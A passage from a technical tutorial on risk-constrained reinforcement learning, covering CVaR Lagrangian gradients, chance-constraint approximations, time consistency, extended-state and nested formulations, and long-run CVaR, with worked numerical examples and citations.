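**The policy parameters.** For fixed η and λ, the terms −λη and +λℓ do not depend on θ. What remains is the expectation of a single number per episode,

W = R − (λ/ε) × (C − η)+.

W does not contain θ, which affects only how probable each episode is. The score identity for E[R − λC] therefore applies without change:

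∇θ L = E[ W × ∇ log P(τ) ].

The agent makes an episode more likely in proportion to its reward minus a penalty on only the part of its cost above η. Each unit of cost above η adds λ/ε to the penalty, so a smaller tail fraction ε makes the penalty steeper. At λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, each unit adds 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. With η = 50, a Policy B episode that costs 300 has a penalty of 500, and the episodes that cost 0 or 50 have none. Under a constraint on the average cost with the same λ, the episodes that cost 300, 50 and 0 would have penalties of 30, 5 and 0.

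**The threshold variable.** Only F depends on η, so the gradient is −λ times its slope:

∂L/∂η = −λ × ( 1 − P(C ≥ η) / ε ).

The update raises η if more than a fraction ε of episodes cost at least η, and lowers it if fewer do. For Policy B, 10% of episodes cost at least 20, so the update raises an η of 20, but only 2% cost at least 100, so it lowers an η of 100. So η follows the VaR as the policy changes, and the agent only needs to count the episodes that cost at least η.

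When the factor λ is 0, the gradient in η is also 0, so η stops adjusting as the policy changes. An implementation can avoid this by dropping λ and updating η by gradient descent on F, because a positive λ changes only the size of the step.

**The multiplier.** L is linear in λ, with

∂L/∂λ = −( η + E[(C − η)+] / ε − ℓ ).

Training minimises over λ, so it moves λ against its gradient, adding a step size times F(η) − ℓ and never letting λ fall below 0. With a limit ℓ of 25, a step size of 0.01 and η = 50, Policy B's gap is 150 − 25 = 125 and λ rises by 1.25. If η were still at 100, the gap would appear to be 155 and λ would rise by 1.55. So λ rises too fast when the threshold η lags behind the policy. Chow and colleagues' training loop avoids this by updating η fastest and λ slowest.

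### Why the policy gradient can ignore the moving threshold

The gradient in θ treats η as a constant, although the VaR depends on the policy. Suppose η always takes its best value for the current policy, η*(θ). By the chain rule, the derivative of the CVaR is the derivative of F with η held fixed, plus the slope of F in η times the derivative of η* with respect to θ. The slope in η is 0 at a minimum, so the second term vanishes. This is the envelope theorem, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses to justify holding η fixed when there is no probability atom at η.

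Policy B does have an atom at its VaR, but holding η fixed still gives the right gradient at ε = 0.05, because F has a single lowest point at 50 and a small change in the probabilities does not move it. When F has a flat bottom, the gradient depends on which minimiser is used. At ε = 0.02, any η from 50 to 300 minimises F for Policy B. With η = 50, an episode that costs 300 has a penalty of 250λ/ε. With η = 300 it has none, so the gradient no longer discourages the worst episodes. The two gradients differ because the CVaR itself has a corner here. It falls if episodes that cost 300 become slightly rarer than 2%, but stays at 300 if they become slightly more common.

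### The kink at η

The function (C − η)+ has a corner where C equals η. The corner causes no problem if no episode has a cost of exactly η. If the cost distribution has an atom at η, F has different slopes on either side of that point. For Policy B at η = 50, the slopes are −1 and 0.6. Any number from −1 to 0.6 is a subgradient and can be used in place of the missing derivative. In the sampled version of the formula, choosing a subgradient means choosing a weight from 0 to 1 for episodes whose cost is exactly η. Chow and colleagues use a weight of 1, so their gradient contains P(C ≥ η) instead of P(C > η).

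No fixed weight is right for every policy. With a weight of 1, the update at η = 50 raises η. Just above 50 the slope is 0.6, so the next update lowers it again. With a constant step size, η keeps jittering around 50, and the jitter dies out only if the steps shrink, as Chow and colleagues require in their convergence proof. The jitter has little effect on the policy gradient, because an episode whose cost is close to η has an excess close to 0 whether the cost is above or below η.

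### A stationary point need not be the best policy

The other, more serious difficulty is that the problem is generally not convex in the policy parameters θ. In portfolio problems, the formula gives a problem that is convex in the portfolio and η together, so any local optimum is a global one. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper assumes that the distribution of the uncertain quantities does not depend on the decision, and calls this assumption essential for its key results on convexity. In reinforcement learning, the distribution does depend on the policy. E[R] and F, like the mean cost, generally lack the shape in θ that a convex problem requires, and the formula does not change this.

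The remaining guarantee is local. Chow and colleagues aim for a local saddle point of L, where no small change to the policy and η would raise L and no change to λ would lower it. The constraint must hold there, because otherwise a larger λ would lower L. The term λ × (F − ℓ) must also be 0, because if there were slack and λ were positive, a smaller λ would lower L. So L equals the expected reward at the saddle point. For any nearby policy and η that meet the constraint, the expected reward is at most their L, which is at most L at the saddle point. They therefore can't have a higher expected reward than the saddle point, but this argument doesn't rule out a much better policy further away.

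In one experiment by Chow and colleagues, a buyer can accept the current price of a good or wait, for up to 20 steps. The agent minimises the average cost while keeping the CVaR of that cost over the worst 5% of episodes at or below 3. The version that updates from whole episodes found a policy with an average cost of 1.997 and a CVaR of 2.00, a third below the limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optimality. Their actor-critic version, which also learns to predict future cost, reached an average of 1.343 with a CVaR of 2.208. The actor-critic policy could take account of the cost so far, so the difference in optimisers may not explain the whole gap, but a policy with a much lower average cost was available well within the limit.

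Chow and colleagues suggest using up the slack by mixing the cautious policy with the unconstrained one, which had an average cost of 1.177 and a CVaR of 4.464. They justify this by the convexity of CVaR, but that property applies to averaging costs, and a coin toss between policies averages probabilities. For a fixed η, the F of such a mixture is the average of the two policies' F values. The best η may differ between the policies, so the CVaR of the mixture is at least the average of their CVaRs. This is also why tossing a coin between two policies with a CVaR of 80 could produce a CVaR of 88. Some mixture has a CVaR of exactly 3, because the CVaR changes continuously with the odds. But it can use the unconstrained policy in at most about 41% of episodes, so its average cost is at least 1.66, still far above 1.343.

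The same property makes it harder to prove that the multiplier method works, even with a perfect optimiser. Under a limit on the average, randomising between policies can reach trade-offs that no single value of λ reaches, but under a CVaR limit, randomising adds tail risk of its own. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) studies a wider family of measures that, like CVaR, come from optimising over one extra variable. It proves a parameterised form of strong duality, meaning that the multiplier problem and the constrained one have the same value, under regularity conditions on the constraint. The paper leaves open whether full strong duality holds without such conditions. The resulting algorithm must also find a nearly optimal policy before each update of λ and the extra variable, so it needs more computation than training on the average.

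The gradients can also be hard to use in practice. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) applies this Lagrangian to a four-legged walking robot and reports that updating the policy directly with its gradient is fragile, partly because gradient estimates from sampled episodes are noisy. The method keeps the updates for η and λ and replaces only the policy update.

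## Setting the tail fraction and the limit: CVaR as a conservative bound on a failure probability

Most users start with a tolerance for failure, such as "the cost may exceed 100 in at most 5% of episodes", rather than a limit on CVaR. This tolerance is the chance constraint P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. A CVaR constraint with the same ε and ℓ guarantees it, because CVaR is never below VaR. The CVaR constraint can reduce reward, since it also rules out some policies that meet the tolerance.

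### Why the failure probability is hard to constrain directly

The failure probability is the average of a step function that equals 1 for an episode whose cost exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, give two reasons why it is hard to constrain. If the constraint can only be checked by simulation, checking it takes too much computation when ε is small. The set of acceptable decisions may also be nonconvex, so a weighted average of two acceptable decisions can be unacceptable.

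The two subsystems that each fail in 4% of episodes illustrate this. Suppose an operator can divide the work between them, and a subsystem's failure costs 100 times its share of the work. With ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 0, giving all the work to either subsystem is acceptable, but splitting it equally is not, because at least one of them fails in 7.84% of episodes.

The failure probability can also jump when a design changes slightly. If a design costs 99 in every episode and a small change raises this to 101, the probability of exceeding 100 goes from 0 to 1. Rockafellar (2015), in *Convexity and Reliability in Engineering Optimization*, warns that such discontinuities can arise in engineering design.

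A stochastic policy softens the jump, since the probability of each episode changes smoothly with the policy's parameters. But the step is still flat on both sides of ℓ. With a multiplier λ, every episode above the limit has the same penalty λ, so at ℓ = 100 the agent gains nothing by cutting a cost from 300 to 150. Few episodes have any penalty. A policy exactly at a tolerance of 0.02 averages one violation in a batch of 50 episodes. Tangri and Calliess describe this signal as extremely sparse and sample-inefficient.

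### Replacing the step with a ramp

Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the step with a convex function that is never below it. Choose a number t > 0 and give each episode the value

(1 + (C − ℓ)/t)+.

This is 0 for costs up to ℓ − t, rises in a straight line to 1 at C = ℓ, and keeps rising at the same rate. Since it is at least as large as the step at every cost, its average is at least as large as the failure probability:

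P(C > ℓ) ≤ E[(1 + (C − ℓ)/t)+].

The chance constraint therefore holds if the right-hand side is at most ε for some t. Multiplying that condition by t gives

E[(C − (ℓ − t))+] ≤ εt.

Now write η = ℓ − t for the cost at which the ramp begins. Dividing by ε and rearranging gives

η + E[(C − η)+] / ε ≤ ℓ.

The left-hand side is the Rockafellar–Uryasev function F(η). Its minimum over η is the CVaR, so with the best t the inequality becomes CVaR(C) ≤ ℓ. The condition t > 0 restricts η to values below ℓ, but no η above ℓ could satisfy the inequality, because F(η) is never less than η. Letting t shrink towards 0 covers η = ℓ.

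Policy B has a cost of 0, 50 or 300 with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the limit is 100. With t = 50, the ramp is 0 for costs of 0 and 50, and 1 + 200/50 = 5 for a cost of 300. The ramp's average is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, and no other t gives a lower average. The true failure probability is 0.02, so Policy B passes the chance constraint at ε = 0.05. It fails the CVaR constraint because 0.10 exceeds 0.05 or, equivalently, because its CVaR of 150 exceeds the limit of 100.

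Other convex functions could replace the step, but none gives a tighter bound than the ramp. Nemirovski and Shapiro consider every function ψ that is convex, nonnegative and nondecreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and larger values to the right of 0. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az, where a is its slope at 0. Since ψ is also nonnegative, ψ(z) ≥ (1 + az)+. The right side is the ramp with a different scale, and the search over t already covers every scale. If a were 0, ψ would be at least 1 everywhere and the bound would be useless. In *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015), the ramp is best in the sense that, for any convex increasing upper bound on the step, some rescaled ramp is at or below it at every point.

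The result covers only constraints that average a convex function of each episode's excess cost. Among these functions, Nemirovski and Shapiro often prefer the exponential, ψ(z) = eᶻ, although it gives a looser bound. When the cost is a sum of independent terms with known distributions, the exponential's average can have a simple formula, while CVaR usually has to be estimated by sampling. An agent that already learns from sampled episodes gains little from such a formula. Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of the cost, gives an even stricter constraint.

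### How much of the tolerance the bound gives up

The buffered probability of exceedance is the smallest average of the ramp over all t. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) describes it roughly as the share of worst outcomes whose average cost equals the limit. It is the inverse of CVaR, which takes a share of worst outcomes and returns their average cost. For Policy B with a limit of 100, it is 0.10, because the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of (0.02 × 300 + 0.08 × 50) / 0.10 = 100.

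Requiring CVaR ≤ ℓ at tail fraction ε is the same as requiring a buffered probability of at most ε. The ratio of the buffered probability to the true failure probability shows how much of the allowed failure probability the constraint leaves unused.

For exponential costs with mean μ, the probability of exceeding ℓ is e^(−ℓ/μ). Norton and colleagues derive a buffered probability of e^(1−ℓ/μ), which is e ≈ 2.72 times as large whatever the limit. If the CVaR equals ℓ, the failure probability is ε/e. For a Pareto distribution, whose tail probability falls in proportion to cost⁻ᵃ, the ratio of the buffered probability to the failure probability is (a/(a − 1))ᵃ. This ratio is 4 at a = 2 and grows without bound as a approaches 1.

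For a Gaussian cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CVaR at ε = 0.05 is about μ + 2.06σ, and the cost exceeds that level with probability about 0.02.

If a policy fails with probability p ≤ ε, and its cost is M > ℓ when it fails and 0 otherwise, its CVaR is Mp/ε. It therefore meets the limit ℓ only if p ≤ εℓ/M. The table's second column gives the failure probability at which the CVaR at ε = 0.05 equals the limit. The third gives the tail fraction at which the CVaR constraint would allow failure probabilities up to 0.05.

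| Cost distribution | Failure probability | Tail fraction that allows 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 0.0125 | 0.20 |
| 0 or 10ℓ | 0.005 | 0.50 |

For light-tailed costs, a CVaR constraint therefore uses somewhat less than half of the stated tolerance, and it uses less as failures become more severe. A user who only cares whether the cost crosses ℓ gives up performance for protection they don't need. According to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), CVaR approximations are often overly conservative in practice and reach significantly worse objective values than reformulations that model the step at ℓ with binary variables.

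The CVaR constraint is conservative only for policies that satisfy it, and training may not produce one. Tangri and Calliess trained two CVaR-constrained algorithms on three simulated tasks with a failure tolerance of ε = 0.02, using 30 runs per task. Over the second half of training, the average failure probabilities were 0.038, 0.015 and 0.020 for one algorithm and 0.048, 0.045 and 0.354 for the other. Only one of the six was clearly below the tolerance. The algorithms were baselines for a competing method, so better tuning might have improved them, but the results are a good reason to measure the failure probability instead of relying on the bound.

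### What is convex, and what is not

In Nemirovski and Shapiro's setting, the decisions that satisfy the CVaR constraint form a convex set if each outcome's cost is convex in the decision. A policy instead changes the probabilities of episodes, so the relevant way to combine two policies is often to choose one at random at the start of each episode.

Suppose Policy A costs 10 in every episode, and a riskier policy costs 20 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. At ε = 0.5, the CVaR of each is 10. If a coin toss chooses between them, the cost is 20 with probability 0.125, 10 with probability 0.5, and 0 with probability 0.375. The CVaR is

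(0.125 × 20 + 0.375 × 10) / 0.5 = 12.5,

so the mixture breaks a limit of 10 that both policies meet.

Averaging the costs instead, as an investor does by putting half the money into each asset, gives a cost of 15 with probability 0.25 and 5 otherwise. The worst half averages (0.25 × 15 + 0.25 × 5) / 0.5 = 10, which is within the limit. The abstract of *Buffered probability of exceedance* (2018) states both facts in general form. The buffered probability is quasi-convex when random costs are added, so a weighted average of two costs never has a higher buffered probability than the worse of the two. It is concave when their distributions are mixed, so a mixture's buffered probability is at least the average of the two costs' buffered probabilities.

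The coin toss exceeds the limit because Policy A meets it only with η = 10 and the riskier policy only with η = 0, while the mixture must use a single η. At η = 10, F is 10 for Policy A and 15 for the riskier policy, for an average of 12.5.

The failure probability does not have this problem, because under a mixture it is exactly the average of the two policies' failure probabilities. A coin toss between policies that meet a chance constraint therefore always meets it too. Here the mixture's cost exceeds 10 in 12.5% of episodes, well within a tolerance of 50%. So the convexity that justifies replacing the chance constraint with CVaR in portfolio problems does not justify it in reinforcement learning, at least when the choice is among mixtures of policies. The remaining reason to use CVaR is that its penalty grows with the excess, so cutting a cost from 300 to 150 counts as progress.

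If an operator deploys several trained policies and assigns each episode to one at random, the CVaR over all episodes can exceed the limit even when every policy meets it on its own.

### Choosing the numbers

The following procedure starts from a stated tolerance.

1. Express the tolerance per episode. If a robot may fail once in 1,000 hours and an episode lasts half an hour, ε is 0.0005. Leave the costs undiscounted, as Chow and colleagues do for chance constraints, because a late failure is usually as bad as an early one.
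2. Decide whether severity above ℓ matters. If every failure is equally bad, constrain the failure probability directly. Otherwise, begin with CVaR ≤ ℓ at the same ε. Uryasev and Pertaia (2019), in *How to Supplement the Safety Requirements*, recommend a similar upgrade for industrial safety rules.
3. Check what the constraint allows for the worst events. If costs are never negative, the worst fraction ε of episodes contributes at most εℓ to the mean cost. Episodes that cost m or more, for any m above ℓ, all belong to that tail, so their probability is at most εℓ/m. With ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 25, a crash that costs 1,000 can happen in at most 0.125% of episodes. If that is too often, raise the cost of a crash.
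4. Train the policy, then estimate its failure probability and CVaR on fresh episodes. If the failure probability is above the tolerance, lower ε or ℓ and train again.
5. If the failure probability is far below the tolerance and the lost reward matters, loosen the constraint.

This procedure becomes impractical at very small ε. In *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, Nemirovski (2012) considers values such as 0.00001 necessary in engineering and calls estimating CVaR by simulation completely impractical at such values. At ε = 0.00001, a million episodes contain only ten from the tail.

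### Loosening a constraint that is too strict

The simplest way to loosen the constraint is to keep ℓ and enlarge the tail fraction. Mausser and Romanko (2014), in *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario based value at risk*, point out that the CVaR level need not match the level of the VaR it replaces. For a tolerance of 0.05, the table gives a tail fraction of about 0.13 as a starting point if costs look light-tailed. If the trained policy still fails in fewer than 5% of episodes, the fraction can be increased, and if it fails in more, the fraction can be moved halfway back to its previous value. Each trial needs further training, and the failure probability may not rise steadily with the tail fraction, because training finds only locally good policies.

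Once the tail fraction is larger than the tolerance, the constraint no longer guarantees that the failure probability is within the tolerance, so it has to be measured for each candidate policy. A larger tail fraction also allows more extreme costs. Suppose the limit is 100 and all but 1% of episodes cost nothing. A tail fraction of 0.05 then allows a cost of at most 500 in the remaining 1%, while a tail fraction of 0.20 allows 2,000. A second CVaR constraint at the original ε, with a higher limit, can rule out these more extreme costs.

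Another option is to change the costs in a way that leaves the set of failures unchanged. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming*, multiply the excess C − ℓ of each scenario by its own positive number. The sign of the excess stays the same, and so does the chance constraint, but the CVaR changes. For Policy B at ℓ = 100, the excesses are −100, −50 and 200. Multiplying the first by 4/3 and the second by 8/3 makes both −133.3. The CVaR of the rescaled excess is then

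(0.02 × 200 − 0.03 × 133.3) / 0.05 = 0,

so Policy B passes. Jiang and Chen prove that suitable multipliers exist whenever the best solution of the chance-constrained problem is strictly below its limit with probability greater than 1 − ε. Finding the best multipliers is NP-hard, however, and their method assumes a fixed list of scenarios, which training does not have because the episodes change with the policy.

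Capping the cost return at some level above ℓ is a simpler version that works during training. With a cap of 150, Policy B's CVaR falls from 150 to (0.02 × 150 + 0.03 × 50) / 0.05 = 90, within the limit of 100. Unlike a larger tail fraction, a cap preserves the guarantee, since the capped cost exceeds ℓ in exactly the same episodes as the original cost. However, a cost of 30,000 now counts the same as 150. As the cap approaches ℓ, the penalty turns back into a step, and the agent again learns nothing from making a bad failure less severe.

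## Deciding which cost to constrain and what the policy must remember

So far the risk measure has applied to the total cost of one episode. A designer can also apply it to the cost of a single step, or reapply it at every step to the remaining cost. This choice can reverse the ranking of two policies, and it determines what the agent has to remember.

### Static, long-run and nested risk

Suppose a warehouse robot works in shifts of 100 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it blocks an aisle. Under a "scattered" policy, it blocks an aisle with probability 0.05 at each step, independently. Under a "clustered" policy, a fault at the start of 4% of shifts makes it block an aisle for the whole shift, and it never blocks one in the other shifts.

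Static risk applies the measure once, to the total cost of the shift. Long-run risk applies it to the cost of a single step in steady operation. Nested risk starts from the last step and works backwards. At each step it takes the risk of the next cost plus the risk already calculated for everything after it:

c₀ + ρ(c₁ + ρ(c₂ + …)).

The table gives all three for CVaR at ε = 0.05, with no discounting.

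| Policy | Long-run | Static | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 1 | 9.9 | 100 |
| Clustered | 0.8 | 80 | 80 |
| Clustered, with a warning | 0.8 | 80 | 100 |

The scattered policy is far better by static CVaR, because even its worst shifts have only about ten blocked steps. The clustered policy is better by the other two measures. Long-run CVaR depends only on how often a step goes wrong and how badly, so it doesn't reflect that the clustered policy's bad steps all fall in the same shift. Nested CVaR gives the scattered policy 100 because the worst 5% of outcomes at every step is a blocked aisle, and it adds these up as if they all happened in one shift, which has a probability of 0.05 to the power 100.

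In the third row, a warning light comes on in 20% of shifts, and the fault follows in one in five of those. The cost distribution is unchanged, but the nested CVaR rises to 100 because the risk after a warning is already 100 and more than 5% of shifts have a warning. Nested risk therefore depends on when information arrives as well as on the distribution of costs.

Static risk suits harm that adds up within an episode, such as wear, radiation dose or lost money. Long-run risk suits a process that never ends and in which each bad period does its damage separately. Nested risk suits an agent that must be able to justify each decision by the risk remaining at that moment.

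### Why static CVaR is time-inconsistent

An agent with a static CVaR limit may plan an action that looks wrong by the same measure when it is time to act. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the first stage of a task costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The agent then chooses between a sure cost of 10 and a gamble that costs 50 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0.

The worst 10% of episodes are exactly those with the bad start, whatever the agent does later, because an episode with a good start has a total cost of at most 50. The static CVaR is therefore 100 plus the average second-stage cost after a bad start. That is 105 if the agent gambles and 110 if it accepts the certain cost of 10, so the best plan is to gamble.

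If the agent recalculates after the bad start, applying CVaR at ε = 0.1 to the remaining cost, the gamble has a CVaR of 50 and the sure option has a CVaR of 10, so the agent takes the sure 10. Its CVaR across all episodes is then 110. With a limit of 107, the original plan meets the constraint but this choice breaks it, even though the sure option looks more cautious.

*Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) defines time consistency, the property that fails here. If two cost sequences are identical up to some time and the first is at least as good as the second from then on, then under a time-consistent measure the first must also be at least as good at the start. In the example, the sure 10 has the lower CVaR at the second stage after either start, but always taking it has the higher CVaR at the outset.

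The tail fraction changes during the episode. After the good start, none of the remaining distribution is in the tail, whereas after the bad start all of it is, so the agent should then compare averages.

### The cost-so-far state

*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) showed that minimising static CVaR, also called average value-at-risk, reduces to an ordinary MDP with an extended state. The reduction relies on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Once η is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected excess E[(C − η)+], and the excess depends on the past only through the cost already incurred.

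Chow and colleagues use the same idea for the constrained problem. They add a number s to the state, which is the budget that remains before the cost reaches η. It starts at s₀ = η and changes at every step by the rule

sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ − cₜ) / γ.

With η = 50, γ = 0.9 and a first cost of 23, the budget becomes (50 − 23) / 0.9 = 30. Dividing by γ adjusts the budget for the next step, where discounting makes each unit of cost count for less. When the episode ends after T steps, the agent receives a penalty of (λ/ε) × (−s_T)+, which is zero unless it has exceeded the budget. Discounted back to the start, this penalty equals the Lagrangian's (λ/ε) × (C − η)+ term. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train on the extended state.

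In the two-stage task with η = 60 and γ = 1, a bad start leaves a budget of −40, so every further unit of cost adds a unit to the excess. The agent therefore compares average costs and chooses the gamble, which averages 5, over the sure cost of 10, as the best plan requires. After a good start the budget is 60, and neither option can exceed it. The inconsistency disappears because the state now includes the remaining budget, which determines how risk-averse the agent should still be.

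For each η, the agent can solve this problem by working backwards from the last step, then search over η for the lowest CVaR. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) derives similar equations for other static risk measures. If the measure applies to the largest single cost of an episode instead of the total, the agent must remember the largest cost so far, and *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) adds this running maximum to the state.

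Tracking the extra number adds computation. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, note that researchers have considered the method inefficient because the cost so far can take a continuous range of values. The method adds less computation when costs count violations. Without discounting, the budget then starts at η and falls only in whole steps. Once it is negative, how far it is below zero no longer affects the best action, because all further cost counts in full. A neural network needs one more input for the extra number.

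The budget also explains some behaviour that a designer may not want. Cost carries no penalty until the budget runs out, so an agent with a budget of 60 and one step to go would accept a cost of 50 for any gain in reward, however small. Once the budget is gone, each further unit of cost carries a penalty of λ/ε, but the agent has no special aversion to large losses. A limit on the average cost, or a second CVaR limit at a different ε, would discourage the agent from incurring cost freely while it has budget left.

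### What a policy without memory loses

A policy that sees only the original state can't always match the best plan. In the two-stage task, suppose the state at the second stage does not reveal how the first stage went, and raise ε to 0.2. The tail now holds all the bad starts and an equal share of good ones. The best plan gambles after a bad start and takes the sure 10 after a good one, which gives a CVaR of

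(0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 150 + 0.10 × 10) / 0.2 = 57.5.

A policy without memory must behave the same way after both starts. Always taking the sure 10 gives 60, always gambling gives 75, and no random mixture of the two does better than 60. No memoryless policy would therefore meet a limit of 58.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) reports that the best policy for static CVaR generally depends on history, but that practitioners commonly train simpler, memoryless policies. It cites several papers in which such policies performed well. The policy gradient computed from whole episodes is still correct for these policies because it needs no Bellman equation. Any loss in performance comes from excluding policies that use history, and its size depends on the task. If the state already shows the cost so far, as when a damaged robot can sense its damage,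 there may be no loss.

The policy may also need to randomise when CVaR is a constraint rather than the objective. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a deterministic policy on the extended state is enough to optimise static CVaR. Chow and colleagues, citing Bäuerle and Ott, state that a deterministic policy is also enough under a CVaR constraint, but a one-step example contradicts this. Suppose one action earns 0 at no cost and another earns 1 at a cost of 100, with ε = 0.5 and a limit of 60. The only deterministic policy within the limit earns 0. Choosing the costly action 30% of the time gives a CVaR of 0.3 × 100 / 0.5 = 60 and an average reward of 0.3. Randomising helps because the agent is trading reward against risk and can now use the whole limit.

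### Dynamic programs that track the tail fraction

Because the cost so far has no natural bound, many researchers preferred to add a different number to the state, the tail fraction that remains. It always lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, CVaR splits over the next state s:

CVaR_ε(C) = max over w of Σ w(s) × CVaR_ε′(C given s), with ε′ = ε × w(s) / P(s).

The adversary chooses the weights w from CVaR's risk envelope, so they sum to 1 and no w(s) exceeds P(s)/ε. In the two-stage task at ε = 0.1, the adversary puts all the weight on the bad start, where ε′ becomes 1.

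In 2015 Yinlam Chow and three co-authors turned this formula into an algorithm for finding the best policy, and many later papers built on it. Hau and colleagues proved that the algorithm can fail however finely it divides the tail fraction. Their counterexample uses rewards. The version here reverses the signs and adds 100 to every outcome so that no cost is negative. An episode starts at a junction or on a main road, with probability 0.5 each. The main road costs 90. At the junction the agent chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The tail fraction is 0.5.

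The table shows the weighted risk for three choices of the weight w on the junction.

| Weight on the junction | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 100 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Gamble | 114 | 96 | 60 |

A real policy fixes its action before the adversary picks the worst weight. The sure option then has a CVaR of 100 and the gamble has a CVaR of 114, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 100. The algorithm instead lets the agent choose after seeing the weight. It takes the lower number in each column and then the highest of those, which is 96, at a weight of 0.6. No policy has a CVaR of 96, so a designer with a limit of 98 would wrongly conclude that the task was feasible. The two actions also tie at a weight of 0.6, so the algorithm gives no reason to avoid the gamble, which is the worse choice.

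Hau and colleagues point out that the formula is still valid for evaluating a fixed policy, and that the problem does not affect methods based on the cost so far. VaR also avoids the problem, because its version of the formula has no adversary and the tail is split in the agent's favour. The split and the policy are then chosen with the same aim, so they can be chosen in either order.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to inconsistent choices of weights. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting tail fraction, because different fractions require conflicting actions. They advise training a separate policy for each tail fraction of interest. As a possible repair, Kim and Min have proposed a recursion that predicts both the tail value and the tail probability,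 according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026).

The same paper describes another problem with several distributional reinforcement learning algorithms. They train a network to predict the whole distribution of future returns, then use that distribution to pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy is optimal for neither static nor nested risk. The algorithms restart the tail fraction at every state, like the agent that recalculated after the bad start.

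### Nested risk and its policy gradient

A designer who wants a time-consistent measure has little choice. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones. With nested risk, the policy needs no memory of past costs, because the Bellman equation holds on the original state:

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ × max over ξ of Σ P(s′|s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′) ].

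Here V(s) is the risk from state s onwards, and ξ is the adversary's reweighting of the next state. For CVaR, ξ is again capped at 1/ε. In the two-stage task at ε = 0.1, the second stage has value 10, from the sure option, and the start has value 110. The plan to gamble has a nested risk of 100 + 50 = 150.

A limit on nested CVaR does not guarantee the same limit on static CVaR, because the nested value can be lower. For the scattered robot it is far higher, at 100 against 9.9. But suppose that, at ε = 0.1, an episode has a 5% chance of reaching a state where a cost of 100 is certain, and otherwise reaches a state where that cost has probability 1/19. Exactly 10% of episodes then cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the static CVaR is 100. The two states have CVaRs of 100 and about 53, and the worst 10% of first-step outcomes contains them in equal proportion, so the nested CVaR is only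 about 76. Nested CVaR is also hard to relate to any tolerance a user might state, since it doesn't describe the worst 5% of anything observable.

Nested risk loses part of its computational advantage when it is used as a constraint. Ahmadi and colleagues study problems where both the objective and the constraints are nested risks. Their method multiplies the constraint cost by λ, adds it to the main cost, and solves one Bellman-type program for the sum. By subadditivity, the risk of the sum is at most the sum of the risks, so the program gives only a lower bound on the best achievable risk. The bound is exact for ordinary averages. The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting policy meets the limits, so a user would have to check. If the objective is average reward, the agent needs one recursion under the true probabilities and another under the adversary's.

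Tamar and colleagues derived a policy gradient for nested coherent risk, which Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*, restate:

∇V(s₀) = E_ξ[ Σ γᵗ × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) × h(sₜ, aₜ) ].

For CVaR, h(s, a) is γ/ε times the average amount by which V(s′) exceeds its VaR at state s. This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev penalty again, with a separate threshold in every state. The subscript ξ creates a difficulty because the episodes must come from the adversary's transition probabilities. At ε = 0.05, three steps of reweighting can make a path up to 8,000 times as likely as it really is. Tamar and colleagues assumed that the agent could sample from this distribution, but Huang and colleagues note that this is rarely possible when the agent learns from a real environment. They instead estimate how much more often the reweighted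 process would visit each state, and correct ordinary samples accordingly.

Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor policy even when the gradient is exact. Huang and colleagues consider a choice between an arm that costs 1 with probability 0.8 and an arm that always costs 0.5. If the policy plays the risky arm with probability θ and ε = 0.1, the CVaR is 1 for every θ above 0.125, because the worst 10% of outcomes all cost 1. The gradient is therefore zero in that region, even though θ = 0 would halve the CVaR. Static CVaR has the same flat region, since the problem has a single step. For longer problems, they prove that a policy where the nested gradient is zero need not be the best one, and they found it easy to construct problems where the gap between the two is large.

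### Long-run CVaR

Some systems have no episodes. For a machine or a power store that runs indefinitely, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the cost of one period once operation has settled down. Their optimality equation uses the original state only:

V(s) + CVaR = min over a of [ v + E[(C(s, a) − v)+] / ε + E[V(s′)] ].

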